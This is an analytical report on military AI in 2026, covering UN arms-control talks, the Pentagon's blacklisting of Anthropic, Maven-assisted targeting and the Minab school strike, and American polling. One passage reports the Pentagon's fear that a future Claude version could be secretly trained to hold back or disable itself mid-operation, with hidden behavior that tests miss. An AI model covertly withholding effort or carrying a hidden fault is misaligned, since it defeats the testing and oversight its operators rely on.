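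Supporters of the American position would say that the law covers this too, because a careful commander would have foreseen that refugees might use the road and sent the drone for ten minutes at a time. But the law sets no time limit, so one army may settle on ten minutes and another on two days, and both can say they comply. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A treaty could set limits on time and area, or forbid autonomous weapons that target people, as the ICRC has proposed.

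It is also unclear who is responsible when software mistakes a civilian for a target. A soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian has committed a war crime, but in the software case there may be no one who intended the killing, and a prosecutor would have to show that somebody was reckless in building, approving or launching the weapon.

The best American arguments are about how a treaty could go wrong. A ban might rule out a weapon that would have hit fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would, and it would be hard to amend as the technology changed. Countries that ignore the present law might also ignore the new one. These are good reasons for a narrow treaty with regular reviews, but weaker reasons for refusing to negotiate, because a state in the CCW can still reject the text at the end.

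Russia makes nearly the same argument. Its delegate said in September that existing law fully applies, that human control matters, and that each state should choose the form of that control. Under such a rule, an army would decide for itself whether it was complying.

In 2023 the United States joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects an army can't limit as the law of war requires. That law already prohibits these weapons, as it does the weapons that China's paper offered to ban, which kill indiscriminately.

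### What a vote is worth as evidence

A government gives up almost nothing by voting for a General Assembly resolution. Even one that planned to build every autonomous weapon it could would gain some goodwill by voting yes. The call to action that China endorsed in The Hague similarly forbade nothing, so China's army did not break the promise when it published thousands of requests for AI in 2023 and 2024, including software for finding targets.

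A vote against a resolution is better evidence of a government's position than a vote for one, because voting against draws criticism. The American votes of 2025 show that Trump's officials would rather vote with Russia and North Korea than accept even informal UN discussions of military AI. But those votes are poor evidence about weapons policy. The US votes changed between December 2024 and December 2025 because a new president had a different opinion of the UN, while the wording of the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons stayed the same.

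Diplomats also vote on texts that generals may never read, and votes do not show what orders a drone unit has received. Abstentions are the least informative, because a government may abstain either to keep a treaty possible or to avoid blame for preventing one.

The talks of 2027 and 2028 could produce better evidence of whether the two governments will limit military AI if a draft restricted weapons that both armies want. For example, it might forbid any weapon from searching for targets for more than 30 minutes without contact with a person. A country that accepted this rule would give up some of the drones it wants for a war over Taiwan, so its agreement would be far stronger evidence than all its earlier votes.

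## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Geneva talks concern limits that governments might accept from each other. In early 2026, Anthropic, an American company, insisted on two limits in its dealings with the Pentagon, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The company received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. This history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed.

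### From a contract term to an ultimatum

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy required nearly the same phrase, "any lawful use", in all the department's AI contracts.

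A supplier that accepts this term can't forbid anything the law allows. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them, 3000.09. So the military would decide how much autonomy to give a weapon that ran on Claude, subject mainly to the law of war.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. From December to March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In that post, Michael is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development begins.

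On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department's partners, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the department needed Claude, which conflicted with the first threat's implication that Claude was too dangerous to use.

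Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said it supported all lawful national security uses of AI apart from the two exceptions.

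Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the designation letter the same day, and no deal followed.

### Two laws and two courts

In 2010, Congress passed the older of the two laws that Hegseth used because it feared attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic said the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

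The label's legal effect is much narrower than what Hegseth announced. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. A company that makes boots for the Army could still use Claude to answer customers' emails, which Hegseth's post would have forbidden.

| | Law of 2010 | Law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product and so deny its use |
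| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

Lin had suspended the ban and the 2010 designation in March, but in April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness", quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran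 conflict* (2026).

The final rulings differ partly because the laws are different. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority in Washington, which held that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates the product by shaping Claude's behavior in training, even if it means well. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

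The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, and the wording of the statutes doesn't explain that disagreement. Lin relied on the four-page memo in which Michael justified the label. He wrote that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The majority in Washington saw only a company that had refused a necessary term. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted to replace Claude, but the publicity better explains why it went further. In any case, Michael's email of 4 March is hard to reconcile with his memo of 2 March, in which he called the company an "unacceptable national security threat".

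Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including the parts contractors build. But it can't stop contractors from using Claude elsewhere, and Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects it to agree, because the full court has reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive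 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's main argument is about democracy. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president who misuses autonomous weapons, but they can't remove Amodei. Anthropic's two limits may be sensible, but another company's might not be. For example, an AI supplier with large sales in China could forbid the military from using its model to defend Taiwan.

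The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If accurate, this is the strongest point in the government's favor, because a commander with thirty seconds to stop a missile can't wait for a vendor's approval.

After the US operation to capture Venezuela's president on 3 January, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in it. Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

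The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch. Hegseth himself said there were many other vendors, so Anthropic's refusal to sell a service couldn't stop the military from getting it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the label itself, arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". But ending the contract would also have removed that uncertainty.

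Anthropic can't reach, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. The government, which had feared a shutdown in mid-battle, offered no evidence to the contrary in the lawsuit and later said in a filing that real-time access was not its "true concern". It still feared that Anthropic might secretly train a future version to hold back.

A hidden fault in a new version of Claude is more plausible than it may sound. The Pentagon needs new versions, since it can't rely on models "trapped in amber", as the Washington majority put it. It tests each one before use, but a test could miss behavior that appears only in rare situations. The government conceded, though, that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the same fault could appear in a model whose maker had accepted all the Pentagon's terms. The difference was that the Pentagon didn't trust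 Anthropic, and the evidence that the company had become untrustworthy was mostly that it had argued with the department in public.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Language models make mistaken judgments, which are more dangerous when the models act with little supervision. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from knowing "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and that Anthropic wasn't second-guessing military operations. Anthropic also offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, but said the department had not accepted.

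When a manufacturer says its product is unfit for a job, the claim deserves serious consideration, because manufacturers usually gain by saying the opposite. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its reputation for safety, but it also risked losing a large customer.

The Pentagon could answer that judging reliability is its own job. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic tests and two senior reviews, so if Claude kept mistaking crane trucks for missile launchers, the reviewers should reject the weapon whatever the contract said. A supplier's ban matters most when those checks are weak. The timing strengthens Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon had already cut its testing office and would soon be ordered to rewrite the directive.

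The reliability argument also stops applying if better models pass the tests. Anthropic would then need another reason to refuse, and its offer of joint research suggests that it might not want one. The ban was narrow from the start, too. It covered weapons that act alone but not software that recommends targets to a person, which is how the military reportedly used Claude in the Iran war.

Anthropic argues that AI makes possible surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Suppose an agency can lawfully obtain people's location records, purchases and public posts, and an analyst needs two hours to turn them into a profile of one person. Profiling a city of a million people would take 1,000 analysts about a year, so no agency tries. A language model could do it in days, and each step might be as lawful as before. The cost of labor used to protect people's privacy where statutes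 did not, so allowing "any lawful use" of AI leaves them with only the protection of statutes.

Critics can fairly reply that Congress should fix the law and that nobody elected Anthropic to fill the gap. But Anthropic only declined to do the work itself, and Congress remained free to permit or forbid it.

Trump's June memorandum bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against Americans, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). The ban doesn't resolve Anthropic's objection, which was about legal surveillance.

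### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says OpenAI accepted "any lawful use". The agreement reportedly also included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal message. Anthropic apologized for the message a day later and noted that OpenAI itself had called the announcement of its deal confusing.

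By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth's January order covers every AI contract, so Google and xAI have presumably had to accept the same term. A company could still promise extra safeguards or train its model to refuse certain requests, so models supplied under the same term may not be equally compliant.

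Some of these companies' employees took Anthropic's side. OpenAI and Google staff, acting in their personal capacities, filed briefs in the Washington case in March and April 2026. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" about the dangers of the technology. There is no public sign that the briefs changed any company's terms. Staff had more effect in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the forerunner of today's targeting software, and Google let the contract lapse.

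### What the dispute changed

The clearest effect was on contracts. In September, the Pentagon expected to have all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. More than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the label, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. After the Washington ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

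The dispute's effect on policy is harder to isolate. Several senators introduced bills on military AI in June, and pollsters began asking Americans about the dispute. The Arms Control Association attributes the bills to unease over the administration's changes to AI policy as a whole, including its treatment of Anthropic. The June memorandum also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. Klare infers that officials want to prevent another such dispute, which seems likely because the power fits Anthropic's case so well.

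Human Rights Watch wrote that the January strategy had "apparently removed" the human judgment standard, though the strategy only left it out.

The evidence that companies have learned not to object consists mostly of predictions. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. The warning and the fears are both credible, but no company is known to have dropped a restriction because of what happened to Anthropic, and a company that did would have little reason to announce it.

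Some evidence also suggests that a company can refuse the Pentagon and still work with the government. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. But few companies have a product the government wants this much, and a small drone maker that refused the Pentagon would be in a much weaker position.

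A Chinese company would find it harder to refuse. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly turned down the PLA the way Anthropic turned down the Pentagon. The PLA may not need to ask, since anyone can download and run DeepSeek's models.

### The five questions for a limit in a contract

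Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but allowed its use in software that suggests targets for a person to approve. The terms bound the Pentagon and its contractors only when they used Claude, so the limits no longer applied if an officer switched to another company's model.

Nobody outside the government could check whether the military complied with Anthropic's terms. Anthropic can't see what military users ask Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing the terms. It could have sued over a breach, but only if someone had told it about one.

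The limit seems to have had little effect on the Pentagon. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had never held up the military's use of Claude, and no public evidence shows that the Pentagon had an autonomous weapon ready to use Claude. The company took the larger risk, estimating that the full set of government measures, if the courts allowed them, would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

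Anthropic kept its position under pressure, and the Pentagon avoided the limit by changing suppliers. The limit would have held only if every other company with a good enough model had also refused.

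## AI targeting in the Iran war and the strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. American forces chose targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which still ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. That morning a missile, almost certainly American, hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike, but the aftermath is still a good test of whether a disaster leads a government to limit military AI.

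### How Maven turns data into a strike

Maven collects data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images and drone video, and has over 20,000 users, according to Dataconomy. Language models such as Claude scan and summarize documents for it. Maven doesn't fire weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons.

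Suppose commanders want to destroy a fuel depot on a naval base. Former officials described to reporters a process with roughly five steps.

1. *Identify.* Someone records that the building is a fuel depot, often years before any war. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible enemy sites and makes one office responsible for updating each entry.
2. *Propose.* Maven suggests the depot as a target, gives its coordinates and ranks it against other targets.
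3. *Vet.* Analysts check the evidence and lawyers review the target. Staff also keep "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and mosques. In the last day or two before the strike, reviewers look again and can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images.
4. *Approve.* A commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, signs off.
5. *Strike and assess.* Forces attack, and Maven helps evaluate the damage.

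A person can stop the process at any point before the attack, but later reviewers rely on the earlier ones. If the database lists a school as a fuel depot, the lawyer will conclude that a depot is a lawful target, and the commander will see that a lawyer has approved the target. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the entry with recent evidence.

Maven can also misidentify objects. It correctly identified about 60 percent of them, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report cited by Air Force Times. Newer software may do much better. These errors matter most for moving or unknown targets, but the school stood on a site the US military had known about for years.

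### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds. How long people had to review each target depends on the number of reviewers, which the Pentagon has not published.

The table below assumes that each reviewer spends a full 12-hour shift on targets every day, and that only one person reviews each target.

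| Reviewers | First day (1,000 targets) | Average day in the first month (433 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds each | 1 minute 40 seconds each |
| 5 | 3.6 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 2.8 hours |

A hundred analysts could do a reasonable job at this pace. The number of commanders is a tighter limit, because few officers are senior enough to approve strikes. If five of them had split the first day's targets, they would have had less than four minutes for each, even if they did nothing else.

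They may have approved most of the list earlier, though. The United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades, and the Israeli military says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" choosing sites. Five thousand hours would average five hours for each of the first day's targets. But early reviews go out of date, and three people familiar with American vetting said that older targets may not have been checked again, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Planners also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack.

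The arithmetic shows that officers could have examined the first day's targets carefully at approval only if many of them shared the work. It doesn't show that anyone rushed the decision on the school, and more time wouldn't have helped a reviewer who was looking at an old photograph.

People familiar with Maven told The Washington Post that the speed reduced Iran's ability to strike back. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command and directs the war, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. Hegseth's January strategy had included the phrase "speed wins". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

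PLA writers who want AI to speed up the kill chain could cite the first day of the war in favor of software like Maven. They could instead conclude from the following nine months that a fast kill chain may not win a war. The PLA's target lists for Taiwan presumably also include buildings that have changed use.

### What happened in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

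When news of the bombing reached the school, staff began calling parents to collect their children. Some families were still waiting when the explosions came. The news agency AP (2026) reported that Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, had identified 157 of the dead. They were 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults. Airwars puts the death toll between 157 and 168, while Iranian officials have given figures above 175.

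A US official told AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years earlier, but that the information had not reached enough of the military and intelligence staff. The people who developed the target did not know. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report published by KSL, says Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. Accounts are less clear about what planners thought the building was. One person told The Washington Post that planners had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target, and another mentioned an arms depot in the area.

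In September, independent experts working for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). That rules out a missile that drifted off course, but it fits the account of outdated intelligence, because a missile can hit its intended target even if the target was chosen by mistake. The experts found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and the city of Lamerd, which is a weaker conclusion than a criminal conviction. The US government had not answered their requests for information, and Central Command denies responsibility for Lamerd.

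| Claim about Minab | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Preliminary military findings, the UN experts and AP's investigation | Strong, though Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us" |
| The missile hit the building it was aimed at | The UN experts | A published finding, which the Pentagon has not confirmed |
| The intelligence was outdated | Officials and others briefed on the preliminary findings | Widely reported, but the Pentagon has published nothing |
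| Commanders ignored warnings | Three anonymous sources | Reported by CNN, unconfirmed |
| The military relied too much on AI | US officials cited in press reports | Disputed |
| Claude helped select the school | None | Unknown |

### Was AI to blame?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers who said the Guard compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades. Reviewers who looked only at current satellite photographs, not older ones, would have had little reason to doubt the listing. Software might have noticed the new walls, and an ordinary internet search would have found the school. A former senior defense official, speaking to The Washington Post, also warned against assuming that Maven was involved.

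Another account partly blames the software. According to heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, Maven reportedly took the incorrect classification from the database and passed it on without verification. Both accounts could be true, since people could have made the original mistake and software that drew up target lists much faster could have left them less time to find it.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This may be true, but the evidence that would settle this is in the military's unpublished investigation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web (2026). He also said the use of AI in the strike had not crossed Anthropic's "red lines",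 according to News Times' *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'* (2026). Software could recommend a school by mistake without crossing those lines, provided a person approved the strike.

The most serious claim, from CNN's sources, is that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date, for "expediency" at the start of the war. The alerts were built into the military's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Automation bias doesn't fully explain this. If the sources are right, the weak point was the people in the loop, who accepted the target but disregarded the computer's warnings about it.

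A stricter rule could have blocked approval until someone had dealt with the alert. Suppose a third of the first day's 1,000 targets carried such a warning, and an analyst needed an hour to compare each one with recent images. The checks would have taken about 333 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 28 analysts. Both assumptions are invented, and getting new images might have taken longer. But the United States and Israel chose the day of the attack, so they could have done the checks first.

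More AI might also help. Some targeting experts want software to check each target automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. This is a good idea, but a commander in a hurry could bypass that alert too. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's first director, put the responsibility on the people who vet targets, telling The Washington Post that catching mistakes is "what targeteers are paid to do".

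### An inquiry nobody can read

Within a week, the military had good evidence that the United States was responsible for the strike. The first two stages of its usual three-stage assessment had already indicated this, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July.

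Sources have given two explanations for the missing third-stage review. A US official said that a separate investigation, by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it. One of CNN's sources said the two could have gone ahead together, and that the Pentagon was "in damage control". Pentagon leaders remembered a DIA assessment from the previous year that had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program, and the agency's director had later lost his job. The first explanation accounts for the missing review, but not for what happened to the separate investigation.

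The general submitted a report to Central Command in April, according to members of Congress. In May Cooper testified that the case was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. In late June Hegseth said the findings would come out "when the appropriate time is right", and in July the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing. Trump conceded that month that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. In October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November (recounted in DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). By 26 November the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

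The Minab case may really be complex, since the errors went back years and involved several agencies. But after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon admitted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

Secrecy also hurts the military. The investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, but CNN's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned. Commanders still bombing Iran therefore couldn't use it to avoid the same mistake.

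### The office that kept the no-strike lists

The United States had built an organization to prevent this kind of error. After strikes killed civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed a law in 2019 directing the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties. In 2022 the Pentagon began a program to do this and, at Congress's direction, set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The center's specialists helped commanders plan attacks and confirm that targets were military.

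Hegseth cut these teams by 90 percent, according to Michigan Public (2026). Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the center, told AP that the cuts stopped its work on updating no-strike lists. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration had also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year.

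It is harder to say whether this would have saved the school. Bryant also said the no-strike list was well known to be out of date while he worked at the Pentagon, so the problem existed before the cuts. The analyst's discovery had gone unused under three administrations. Still, an understaffed office might have found the school eventually, but not once it had stopped updating the lists. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence itself violated the law of war's requirement to take all feasible precautions.

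### What changed afterwards

The military sent more analysts to vet targets as the war went on, according to The Washington Post. This is the clearest practical response, but it came from the demands of a fast campaign and may end when the campaign does.

Pentagon policy continued in the same direction after the Minab strike. In March, while investigators were still examining the strike, the Pentagon moved to give Maven permanent funding, and in April it approved the new targeting doctrine. It has also launched Agent Network. It has not announced any rule to stop commanders from bypassing a warning about old intelligence, and there is no public sign that it has rebuilt the civilian protection teams.

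Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries "rarely ask for civilian harm prevention features in AI tools". Companies therefore don't build them. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results, whether a person or a machine made the decision. A military that doesn't assess its AI-assisted strikes can't know whether the software is making them better or worse.

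Congress has done more, but so far it has mostly asked for information. More than 120 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth in March about the use of AI in the strikes. In July, over two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the school strike and a plan to prevent another (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Senators from both parties also put a provision in the defense bill that would withhold most of Hegseth's travel budget until he hands over the report (ABC News, 2026, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*).

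The strike has also hurt the United States diplomatically. Iran's negotiators named their team "Minab 168", after the official death toll. Amnesty International criticized Iran's government for exploiting the victims' families in its propaganda, but the United States can hardly correct Iran's account while refusing to give its own.

A deadly failure can lead to limits. The 2019 law and the 2022 program both resulted from earlier wars, but they took many years, so nine months may be too soon to judge the response to Minab. But those reforms also show how easily limits can be undone. Congress had told the Pentagon to create the protection center, yet a defense secretary could still remove most of its staff before the next big war.

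## What Americans think of military AI and whether it changes policy

Nobody has yet made Hegseth publish the findings on the Minab strike. Voters might have more power than a committee of senators, since they choose the president and Congress. Large majorities tell pollsters that a person should decide before a weapon kills. The effect on policy depends on how firmly they hold that view and whether politicians expect voters to punish them for ignoring it.

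### What pollsters have found

Americans agree most about requiring human approval for lethal force. On 25 February 2026, three days before the war with Iran began, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The firm's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 79 percent wanted a human to always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Republicans and Democrats were equally in favor.

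That is much stricter than Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate" human judgment and lets some weapons fire without anyone approving the shot. Many respondents may assume the stricter rule already exists. They probably also weren't considering cases like a ship's gun that has thirty seconds to stop a missile.

In the same survey, a smaller share, 21 percent, wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent preferred research without deployment and 13 percent opposed even research.

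Americans' views on AI targeting differ by party and age. Three weeks into the war, Quinnipiac University asked, "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" A slight majority was opposed, according to *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but Republicans supported it by two to one. Among adults born from 1997 to 2008, 69 percent were opposed, while those born before 1946 supported it by 47 percent to 32.

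The best recent evidence of what Americans think about the pace of AI is a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure for February, 63 percent. Both polls asked about AI in general, so people who answered "too quickly" may have been thinking about jobs or electricity bills rather than military AI.

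| Survey | Date in 2026 | Adults | Question in brief | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | 25 February | 1,976 | A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | 79% agree | 81% | 81% |
| Morning Consult | 25 February | 1,976 | The US should develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons | 21% agree | 35% | 16% |
| Morning Consult | 25 February | 1,976 | AI companies may restrict how others use their technology | 53% agree | 43% | 58% |
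| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | The military using AI to select targets | 36% support, 51% oppose | 56% support, 27% oppose | 20% support, 72% oppose |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 | AI in the US is developing too quickly | 64% agree | 54% | 76% |

Many Americans have no settled view of military AI. The Reagan Institute, a conservative foundation's policy arm, surveyed 2,507 adults in October and November 2025. Asked whether putting more AI into military systems was a good idea, 47 percent said it was too soon to say, 27 percent called it good, and 24 percent called it bad (Anderson, Shaw and Classen, *National Defense Survey*, 2025).

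### How wording moves the answer

The advocacy group ARI also hired Morning Consult to survey 2,200 adults on 6–8 March (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). About 72 percent supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system could take a life, and 13 percent were opposed. The survey also asked whether AI weapons should ever be free to choose when to kill in war, with no person making the final decision. Anyone who wants compulsory approval should say no to that, but only 57 percent of respondents did, and 29 percent said such weapons should be allowed.

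These were the same people on the same days, so the difference comes from the questions. People tend to agree with what pollsters put to them, and they could support human control by agreeing with the first question but had to disagree with the second. The second question's answer options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", also didn't fit the question, which may have confused some respondents.

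People object less to a similar weapon when it is described in milder terms. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States and China, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). The survey covered six military uses of AI. The most extreme, "an AI-controlled defense system" that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention, was the least popular in every country. Yet the average American still rated it slightly closer to "completely appropriate" than to "not at all appropriate", as did the average respondent in every other country surveyed except Britain.

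Both ARI's weapon and this one kill without human approval, but "defense system" sounds protective and "enemy units" doesn't mention people. The two surveys used different scales and samples, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

Quinnipiac's verb "select" is also ambiguous. Respondents could have pictured software choosing a building and bombing it, or Maven giving a list to an officer. The average American in the Ipsos survey thought it appropriate for AI to identify potential targets for air strikes. So Congress can't tell from the 51 percent who oppose AI target selection whether the public wants to ban Maven or only to make sure that someone checks its work.

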